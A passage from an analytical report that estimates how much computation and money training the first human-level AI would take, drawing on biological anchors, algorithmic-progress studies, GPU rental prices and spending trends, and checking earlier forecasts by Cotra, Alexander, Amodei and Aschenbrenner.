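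Davidson's framework assumes that some quantity of computation would have been enough to build human-level AI in 2020. It also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which models practise. Developers who lack suitable tasks for a model to learn from won't get them by using a larger computer.

### A brain-like algorithm might need very little

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thinks the requirement could be far lower. In his "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small group discovers a learning algorithm similar to the brain's and needs only modest computing power to build human-level AI.

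The best argument for this view comes from human learning. Cotra's central estimate is that a person's brain has done 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of about 30. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* estimates 10²³, which is less than the 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The commenter also argues that the genome is far too small to contain most of what an adult knows, so people must acquire it within one lifetime through a general learning process. Byrnes has guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 training runs to get the settings of such an algorithm right. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, a hundred runs would use 10²⁶ FLOP, less than developers already use for a single leading model.

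The usual reply is that childhood is only the last stage of a much longer training process. Even a small genome can specify what a baby pays attention to, what it wants and the order in which its abilities develop, and those settings evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers might have to search for them too, which would take far more computation than one lifetime of learning.

Cotra's argument that a company would already have paid for a transformative model if one were cheap is weaker here, because buying more computers doesn't give a company an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The lack of such a model is good evidence that the algorithm is missing, but weak evidence about how much computation it would need. If Byrnes is right, the first human-level AI could cost so little to train that its developer could repeat the run at a hundred times the scale without borrowing.

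### The present path might never get there

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of the view that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however much computation developers use. On this view, no amount of spending on the present approach would be enough, and what matters is how long it takes to find another one.

In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis applies a version of the argument to deep learning in general. Deep learning methods need much more data than people do to develop a given ability. Ruthenis argues that they also tend to find the shallowest skill that fits the data, closer to a lookup table than to understanding. On this view, a larger model trained on more examples covers more cases but still struggles with problems unlike those in its training data, which are common in research and in running a company.

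The claim that no amount of computation would be enough is too strong if taken literally. Natural selection produced people through something like 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation in animals' nervous systems, so a large enough search should be able to produce a comparable mind. The more practical claim that no affordable amount would be enough is plausible under Cotra's model, which puts 40% of the weight on anchors with medians of at least 10³⁸ FLOP or on requirements beyond all the anchors.

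The main evidence against LeCun's and Ruthenis's view is that larger models have kept improving, including on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles is hard to explain if the model relies on something close to a lookup table. Its weaker results on business workflows fit their view better. Neither result shows whether more computation will eliminate the remaining weaknesses.

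Byrnes and LeCun could both be right. Present methods might never reach human level at an affordable cost, while a better method might reach it with the computers of 2020. Developers' current spending would then be a poor guide to the price of the first human-level AI, because they would be spending on the wrong method.

### How the largest training runs compare

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for any model. No comparable estimate is available for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. If the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, they would have reached 2–3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the autumn of 2026.

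These figures can't be compared directly with the anchors, because the anchors assume 2020 algorithms. Measurements by Epoch AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, suggest that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Over five years that is a factor of about 240, which makes Grok 4's training equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median. The other estimates are larger than Grok 4's adjusted figure: the short-horizon median by 80 times, the medium-horizon median by about 250,000 times and Davidson's best guess by about 8 million times.

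The run extrapolated for autumn 2026 would be equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a fifth of the short-horizon median. If the physical size of runs and the efficiency of algorithms keep growing at these rates, the largest runs will pass that median in 2027.

The conversion between 2020 FLOP and 2025 FLOP is rough. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year. At that rate, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020, which is less than the lifetime anchor's median. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help larger runs more, so the conversion also depends on the size of the run.

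### How the anchors have fared

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast and judged that her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, was no longer plausible. He attributes most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the expected date of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

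This is good evidence about how quickly effective compute grows, but much weaker evidence about how much a human-level AI needs. The corrected model keeps the old requirement, which cannot be tested until human-level AI exists. Alexander finds that the new date matches current expectations, but many people who hold those expectations have seen the same trends. He concedes that the anchors may have worked partly by luck.

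Alexander also tries to narrow down the anchors. He rules out the anchor based on seconds because, by early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but had not reached human level. He thinks a horizon of years is unlikely too, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. That leaves a horizon of hours to days. He reports that using this anchor alone barely changes the model's forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

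His case against the short horizon is weaker than it looks, because the length of the tasks a model can do differs from the length of the training examples it needs. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes people hours, which supports the idea that models can learn skills for longer tasks from short training examples. The effective compute of the largest training runs also hasn't reached 10³¹ FLOP, so the short-horizon anchor hasn't been tested yet.

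Training on long tasks, however, takes a lot of computation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a whole task and then receives a score, so it may get only one signal after hours of work, compared with one for every word in pretraining. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's post, estimates that current reinforcement learning is a thousand to a million times less efficient than pretraining. If AI can learn the last human abilities only this way, the medium-horizon or long-horizon anchor could still be right.

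Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, had earlier distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of method to make them irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had happened by February 2026, though Yudkowsky was right to expect human-level AI before the 2050s. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses about trends. That criticism has held up well, though Nostalgebraist was more concerned about the price of computing than about algorithms.

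In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph found a problem with the requirement itself. To estimate how far AI methods lagged behind the brain, Cotra looked at how other technologies compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so it is unclear why the result should describe the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The date matters because, with algorithms improving threefold each year, assigning the same requirement to the algorithms of 2010 instead would reduce the computation needed today by a factor of nearly 60,000.

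### Choosing a range

Any estimate of the computation needed should define human-level AI and state which year's algorithms it assumes. For AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, a reasonable working range is 10³¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This range runs from the short-horizon anchor to Davidson's best guess and includes the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the range for 2026 algorithms is about 10²⁸ to 10³³ FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about five times the likely size of the largest training runs in 2026, while the top is hundreds of thousands of times that size. Some probability should remain far below the range because of Byrnes's view, and some above it because of LeCun's.

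An estimate looks too low when a model trained with more compute than it specifies still can't do the work. The lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP has probably failed this test. Grok 4's training compute exceeded that figure after adjusting for algorithmic progress using Epoch AI's estimate, but the model didn't come close to replacing skilled people across the economy. Anyone who still prefers the lifetime anchor has to argue that the true figure is well above its median, that algorithms have improved more slowly than Epoch AI thinks, or that developers are using the wrong method.

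A successful training run can show that an estimate was too high, even if the run is much smaller than the estimate. For example, Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP would have been 100,000 times too high if a model trained with the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 could do nearly all cognitive work.

Training runs will probably pass 10³¹ FLOP in 2027. The results will be informative, but they can't rule out the short-horizon anchor by themselves, because half of that anchor's probability lies above the median. If a model falls short because it can't carry out projects lasting weeks, that would point to a longer horizon and a higher compute requirement. If larger models stop improving on unfamiliar problems, that would strengthen the case for LeCun's view, and raising the estimate by another factor of ten would be the wrong response.

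## Converting computation into dollars

The run price of an AI system is the number of FLOP its training takes, divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Chips and training methods both improve, so the price of training the same system falls each year:

run price in year t = R ÷ (F × hᵗ × aᵗ)

R is the number of FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of a chosen base year, and F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys in that year. The number of FLOP a dollar buys grows by a factor of h each year, and better algorithms divide the number needed by a.

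Suppose training a human-level AI would take 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, which is near the low end of the working range, and a dollar of rented computer time buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training run would then cost about $140 billion. If each year price-performance rises by a third and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cost falls to a quarter of the previous year's, or about $35 billion after one year and $9 billion after two.

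At this rate, $10 billion buys 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and $1 trillion buys 7 × 10²⁹. Across the full working range for 2026 algorithms, 10²⁸ to 10³³ FLOP, the cost would run from $14 billion to more than $1 quadrillion. The run would therefore cost $1 trillion or less only if the requirement is towards the bottom of the range, or if chips and algorithms improve a great deal before anyone attempts it.

R and F have to refer to the same year. Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is based on 2020 algorithms, so dividing it by the FLOP a dollar buys in 2026 gives a misleading price of $14 trillion. Adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year lowers the price to about $20 billion.

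### What a dollar buys in 2026

The figure of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar is for an Nvidia H100 chip rented at $2 an hour. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Training runs achieve only a fraction of that, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed 35%, which would raise the price of a run by about a seventh.

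Rental prices have changed much more. H100 contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in late 2023 and $1.45 to $2.00 in late 2025, but had risen again to $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. H100s without a contract had been sold out since February. Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). At $3 an hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the example run costs about $210 billion.

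The hourly price also depends on the length of the commitment. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate to $4.50 an hour in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The example run would cost about $310 billion at that rate. In the same month, a Chinese provider asked 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) an hour for a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000*.

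During a shortage, market rents include a healthy profit for the chips' owner, whereas the run price assumes the owner only breaks even. For a developer that owns its chips, FLOP per dollar depends on the chips' speed per dollar of purchase price, their utilisation and how long they stay in service. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* implies that the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation for three years, each dollar would yield about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the example run would use up about $30 billion worth of chips.

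Servers, networking, buildings and electricity could easily double that. The average also includes chips that Google and Amazon get at close to manufacturing cost, a price few other developers could get. An efficient owner might therefore pay about $60 billion for a run that would cost someone renting in autumn 2026 more than $200 billion. The $140 billion in the example is a reasonable middle figure.

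### How fast price-performance improves

Since 2023, the performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average since 2016 is similar, as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 did that year. These figures use manufacturers' specified speeds, so the gain in actual training could be smaller or larger.

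Many forecasts use a lower rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, gives an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms. If the example used an annual gain of 49% instead of one-third, the price after two years would be $7 billion instead of $9 billion.

For developers that rent, computation became more expensive in 2026. H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn, and rents for the newer B200 rose 120%, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Silicon Data reports a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August. Even the 35% rise means that a dollar spent renting H100s buys about a quarter less computation. If that were the only hardware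 change over a year, threefold better algorithms would cut the price of the example run from $140 billion to about $64 billion, rather than to $35 billion.

Comparing rents across generations of chips can exaggerate how much the price of computation has risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The chips on offer changed over that period, so some of the increase probably paid for faster machines.

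### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress affects the price more than hardware does, and is much harder to measure. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020), measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

That method's results depend heavily on the chosen target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better algorithms look more important when the target is harder, because an old method can reach an easy target with a bit more computation but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Human-level AI is a very hard target, so progress towards it could look much faster than progress on any existing test.

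The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The paper starts with a scaling law that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. It then assumes that each parameter and each word became more useful over time, as if the model were larger or had more text, and estimates the rate of that improvement. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pretraining.

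Ho has since acknowledged a serious problem with this method, which falsely assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. His 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports another researcher's calculation that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different approach. They combined the results of 38 tests to give each model a single capability score, then related the score to training compute:

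capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation included several sizes trained in much the same way. k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives the natural logarithm of the yearly reduction in the computation needed for a given capability, which is about sixfold.

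The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly improvement, the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. A low k produces a high rate because, if extra computation adds little capability, better algorithms have to explain more of the progress.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the minimum training compute needed for a given test score has fallen. It fits a separate line for each of several scores. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to scores with better data is about 60-fold.

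Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. A version of Qwen3 did better on tests than a Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier, and it used about a tenth of the training compute.

However, a few unusual models can distort these lines. At one score, the fitted rate is almost 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such results made the method unreliable, and that newer models do better partly because developers train them for the tests. But the commenter also thought threefold was too low for catching up, and predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take about 13 times less computation. The MIRI author predicted 20 times less.

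Ho's best guess in his 2026 review is that algorithms and data together improve about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Some also comes from methods that help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP could benefit more than estimates from smaller runs suggest. The gains might also shrink if developers stopped making their runs larger.

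All these rates describe progress on existing tests. Progress towards human-level AI could be faster or slower, so Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a separate multiplier. For the first human-level AI, threefold a year is a cautious central value, and anything from twofold to tenfold is plausible.

### Why the first builder pays more

MIRI's 16-fold to 60-fold rates apply to developers catching up with a capability someone else already has. They can skip many of the leader's experiments and train a smaller model to imitate the leading one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute already used to train the original model.

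Distillation requires an existing model to imitate. If the best existing AI is below human level, imitating it more cheaply doesn't produce a human-level AI.

The rate for the leading developers may not be lower in every respect. MIRI points out that extra computation may bring diminishing gains at the frontier. If so, a better method could be worth a huge increase in computation. But the first developer still has to find that method without a stronger model to learn from.

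Suppose the first human-level AI has a run price of $100 billion, and price-performance improves by half each year. A year later, a follower would pay about $4 billion if algorithms for catching up improve 16-fold, or about $1 billion if they improve 60-fold. If algorithms improve threefold, it would pay about $22 billion. The $1 billion and $4 billion prices assume that human-level AI will be as easy to copy as the much weaker models in MIRI's data, and nobody knows whether it will be.

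Recent experience suggests followers won't be far behind. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind the leading models. The first human-level AI could therefore be extremely expensive even if a system with the same abilities cost far less soon afterwards. This doesn't make the hundredfold repeat cheaper, because its developer is supposed to produce a system more capable than any that exists and so has no stronger model to copy.

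### The price of using a model

By most estimates, the price of using AI has fallen even faster than the price of training it. In a September 2026 analysis covered in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found that the cost of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed accuracy fell about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question, while its later GPT-5.6 Luna could match that accuracy for $0.0004.

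The decline in prices is slowing. Across five tests, prices initially fell 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later they were falling 32% a quarter, or a little under fivefold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of test performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed during a test by the lowest available price per unit of text. They then limited the analysis to models that anyone can download and run, because competition makes it hard for sellers to overcharge for them. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain from better algorithms was about threefold a year.

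This matches the usual estimate for training, but the two figures measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The similarity isn't strong evidence for any of them, because an algorithm can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

Developers can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. They can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense, or first train a large model for the small one to imitate. Prices for users also fall when sellers accept lower profits, which doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Like MIRI's rates, these price declines apply to abilities that models already have. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor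 of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer.

Applying the 13-fold decline to training would therefore greatly understate the cost of the first human-level AI. In the example, the $140 billion run would fall to about $830 million after two years, compared with $9 billion at the fourfold rate. Multiplying by a separate hardware gain would increase the error, because the 13-fold figure already includes cheaper hardware.

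### How much the growth rates matter

The table shows what happens over two years to runs that would cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion today. The top row uses central values for both growth rates, and each other row changes one of them.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Yearly gain in algorithms | $10 billion becomes | $100 billion becomes | $1 trillion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
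| 1.5× | 3× | $490 million | $4.9 billion | $49 billion |
| 1.5× | 2× | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $110 billion |
| 1.5× | 6× | $120 million | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| 1.5× | 10× | $44 million | $440 million | $4.4 billion |
| None | 3× | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $110 billion |
| 0.74× (rents rise 35% a year) | 3× | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |

A run that costs $1 trillion today would cost $110 billion in two years if algorithms improved twofold a year, but only $12 billion if they improved sixfold. Uncertainty about this one rate therefore changes the price by a factor of about nine over two years, and 81 over four. Uncertainty about the hardware trend matters much less. Over two years, the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval for purchased chips give prices that differ by only about 50%.

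Fast progress could bring human-level AI sooner without making the first one cheap. Developers' budgets grow while the price falls, and a developer might train the system as soon as it can afford to, even though waiting another year would save most of the money. The price would then depend as much on how quickly the developer's budget had grown as on how quickly chips and algorithms had improved.

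## Estimating the cost from spending trends

If a developer trains the first human-level AI as soon as it can afford to, the price will be close to whatever the largest training runs cost at the time. This gives a way to estimate the price without knowing how many FLOP the system needs. Take the price of today's largest run, increase it at the rate seen in the past, and stop at the date when forecasters expect human-level AI:

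price after t years = P × gᵗ

P is the run price of today's largest run, and g is the factor by which it grows each year. If P is $1 billion at the end of 2026, g is 2.4, and human-level AI arrives four years later, its run price is about $33 billion.

### How fast the price of training has grown

The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the prices of the training runs for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The rate covers 2016 to 2024 and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They got a similar rate of 2.6 using cloud rental prices. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

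The table shows how many years it takes to get from a $1 billion run to each of the three price levels.

| Yearly growth in price | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion | Years to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 2.4× | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 3.1× | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

If spending grows at the central rate from the end of 2026, a $10 billion run would come in mid-2029, a $100 billion run in spring 2032 and a $1 trillion run in late 2034.

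Developers have disclosed little about the cost of individual models since 2024, but the available estimates fit the trend. GPT-4 cost about $80 million at cloud prices in early 2023, so growth of 2.6-fold a year would give about $540 million two years later. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, is $480 million. For Grok 4, released that July, the trend gives about $740 million. Its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $710 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

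The estimate for GPT-4.5 only weakly confirms the trend of 2.4-fold yearly growth, because it runs from $130 million to $1.2 billion, which would fit anything from 1.3-fold to 3.9-fold. Total computing budgets have grown faster than the trend. OpenAI's roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic spent about 2.6 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. But those budgets include the cost of serving customers, and rising rents account for some of the increase, so the cost of the largest training run may have grown more slowly.

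The starting price is uncertain too. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting only the owner's expenses. Growth of 2.4-fold a year raises that to about $1.1 billion by the end of 2026. An estimate based on cloud prices reaches about $3 billion by then. Starting from $3 billion makes every projected date about 15 months earlier.

An earlier trend did not last. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the cost of the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. GPT-3 cost about $4 million in 2020, so if tenfold growth had continued, the largest run of 2025 would have cost about $400 billion. A later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, and the 2.4-fold rate corresponds to about nine and a half months.

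### Reading off the price at a forecast date

Forecasters' dates refer to quite different systems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect an "automated coder" around 2028 to 2030. Such an AI could take over all the programming at a leading AI developer. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system", one that passes the site's combination of tests, in October 2032. If AI that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter professional-level standard arrives before 2100, the institute's median expert expects it in 2050.

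| Forecast | Date | Run price at 2.4× a year | Run price at 2.0× to 3.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | $6–33 billion | $4–92 billion |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | $160 billion | $56–710 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute: professional-level AI | 2050 | More than world output | More than world output |

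The AI Futures figures are too low for human-level AI, because an automated coder could still be unable to do most other jobs. But it might speed up the research that leads to human-level AI, which would then follow soon after, before the price rose much further. The Metaculus forecast uses the definition closest to the one in this report, and its date implies a run price of the same order as the $100 billion case. If the system costs 15 times as much as the run, a $160 billion run would need a $2.4 trillion system.

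The trend cannot continue until 2050. At the central rate of 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion at the end of 2026 would cost more than $500 quadrillion by the start of 2050, thousands of times the world's present yearly output. Even at 2.0-fold a year it would cost $8.4 quadrillion, dozens of times present output, and no plausible economic growth would close that gap. The central trend would fail sooner, because the training system has to be built before the run can start, and the price of that system would exceed the world's yearly output during 2037.

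For a date as late as 2050, the cost estimate depends almost entirely on when spending growth slows and by how much. Hadshar compares two slower paths. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply that spending on the largest run doubles every 8.4 years. In Cotra's biological anchors model, it doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of national income. If the largest run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, the largest run in 2050 would cost less than $7 billion at the tournament's rate and about $590 billion at Cotra's.

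Taking the growth rate from one source and the date from another is also risky, because many forecasts of the date already assume something about spending. When Hadshar put the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending was the biggest single reason. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2050 may expect it that late partly because they think budgets will level off. Combining that date with rapid growth in spending would then produce a price the forecaster would reject.

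The method also assumes that the first human-level AI will come from one of the most expensive training runs of its time. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm would need little computation, we can't estimate the AI's cost from the trend in spending.

### Using a FLOP requirement instead of a date

Combining spending trends with the estimates of required computation avoids the need for a forecast date. Each year, the price of the largest run grows 2.4-fold, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, and better algorithms make that computation about three times as effective. Multiplying the three shows that effective compute grows about 10.8-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that Crox found in Epoch AI's data.

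The largest training runs in autumn 2026 probably use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 2026 algorithms, the working range for human-level AI is 10²⁸ to 10³³ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 10.8-fold a year, they reach the bottom of that range in about seven months, at a cost of $1.7 billion each, and the top in about five and a half years, at $115 billion each. If the starting run costs $3 billion instead, those figures rise to $5 billion and about $350 billion.

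The computation required varies by a factor of 100,000 across this range, but the price varies only by a factor of about 70. If human-level AI needs ten times more computation than expected, developers reach it about a year later. Cheaper chips and better algorithms account for most of the tenfold increase, so the budget for the largest run has to grow only about 2.3-fold in that year. The price of a run at today's rates is therefore a poor guide to what the first human-level AI would cost. At the top of the range, that price is above $1 quadrillion, and nobody would attempt the run until it fell.

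On these assumptions, a run price of $1 trillion is unlikely. Starting from $1 billion, developers would reach it only if human-level AI needed about 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2026 algorithms, hundreds of times the top of the working range. A *system* price of $1 trillion is much easier to reach, because it corresponds to a run of about $67 billion and a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is inside the range.

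The calculation depends on all three trends continuing for up to five years. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, a system at the top of the range costs about $300 billion instead of $115 billion. If spending levels off, developers have to wait until chips and algorithms improve enough, and the first human-level AI costs whatever the spending limit is. Its developer would then have very little room to increase spending further.

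### How earlier price estimates have fared

The 2022 tournament asked its 169 participants how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. About 30 of the superforecasters answered this question, and their median for 2024 was $35 million. Forecasting closed at the end of October 2022. GPT-4 came out less than five months later, and its final training run cost $40 million even by the accounting method that gives the lowest figure.

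The long-range forecast did worse. If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5 had probably cost more than that by early 2025. Hadshar reports that many forecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, which works badly when the cost more than doubles every year.

Cotra came much closer in her 2020 report. She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with a conservative forecast of $300 million. By the estimates above, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both fall between those figures. She based her forecast on what a company would pay for a transformative model and how much of that would go to the final run. She also expected that the developer of the most expensive run would never release the resulting model, so her $1 billion figure could be right without anyone outside the company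 knowing.

In early 2024, after reports that Sam Altman wanted to raise $7 trillion, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten what future GPT models would cost. He noted that each generation had cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before, and assumed a factor of 30 from then on. He started from $100 million for GPT-4 and an "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, and arrived at $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7.

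These are the prices of training runs. Alexander expected GPT-6 to need about 10 gigawatts of power for six months. Jensen Huang puts the full cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, so a system that size would cost around $500 billion.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cannot have cost $75 billion to train, because OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2025 and 2026, including the cost of serving customers, is roughly $67 billion. Alexander had warned that OpenAI might use the name for a model less than a full generation ahead, and said his prices were for models as far beyond GPT-4 as their numbers would traditionally imply. If the 2.4-fold trend continues, the cost of a training run would reach $75 billion around the end of 2031 and $2 trillion in 2035.

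Alexander also explained that spending will stall if a generation of AI neither impresses investors enough to pay for the next nor makes the next one cheaper to build. Larger models would then have to wait for chips and algorithms to improve. A growth rate measured during a boom does not help predict when this might happen.

In a podcast interview in mid-2024, Dario Amodei said that models then cost about $100 million, that some in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that $10 billion and $100 billion models would follow in 2025, 2026 and perhaps 2027. If chips and algorithms also kept improving, he saw a good chance that those models would be better than most people at most things. He didn't say whether these figures were for the training run or for buying the computers.

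The $1 billion figure was about right, or at most two or three times too high. The later figures were too high for the cost of a single training run. Going from $100 million to $100 billion in three years requires tenfold growth every year, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 cost perhaps $1 billion in total. The $10 billion forecast was met on time if it refers to the cost of a whole computing system, since OpenAI's Abilene site costs about three times that much.

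*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, explicitly estimates the cost of the computers. Aschenbrenner extended the growth in training compute and projected a training cluster that would cost tens of billions of dollars and draw one gigawatt around 2026. He expected hundreds of billions of dollars and 10 gigawatts around 2028, then more than $1 trillion and 100 gigawatts around 2030.

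Abilene, at $31.2 billion and 824 megawatts for computing equipment, is close to Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026 in both cost and power. But his cost and power figures for 2030 are no longer consistent with each other. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost $5 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy only 20 gigawatts. A trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 would therefore be about 20 times the size of the largest sites of 2026, not the 100 times he described.

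### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

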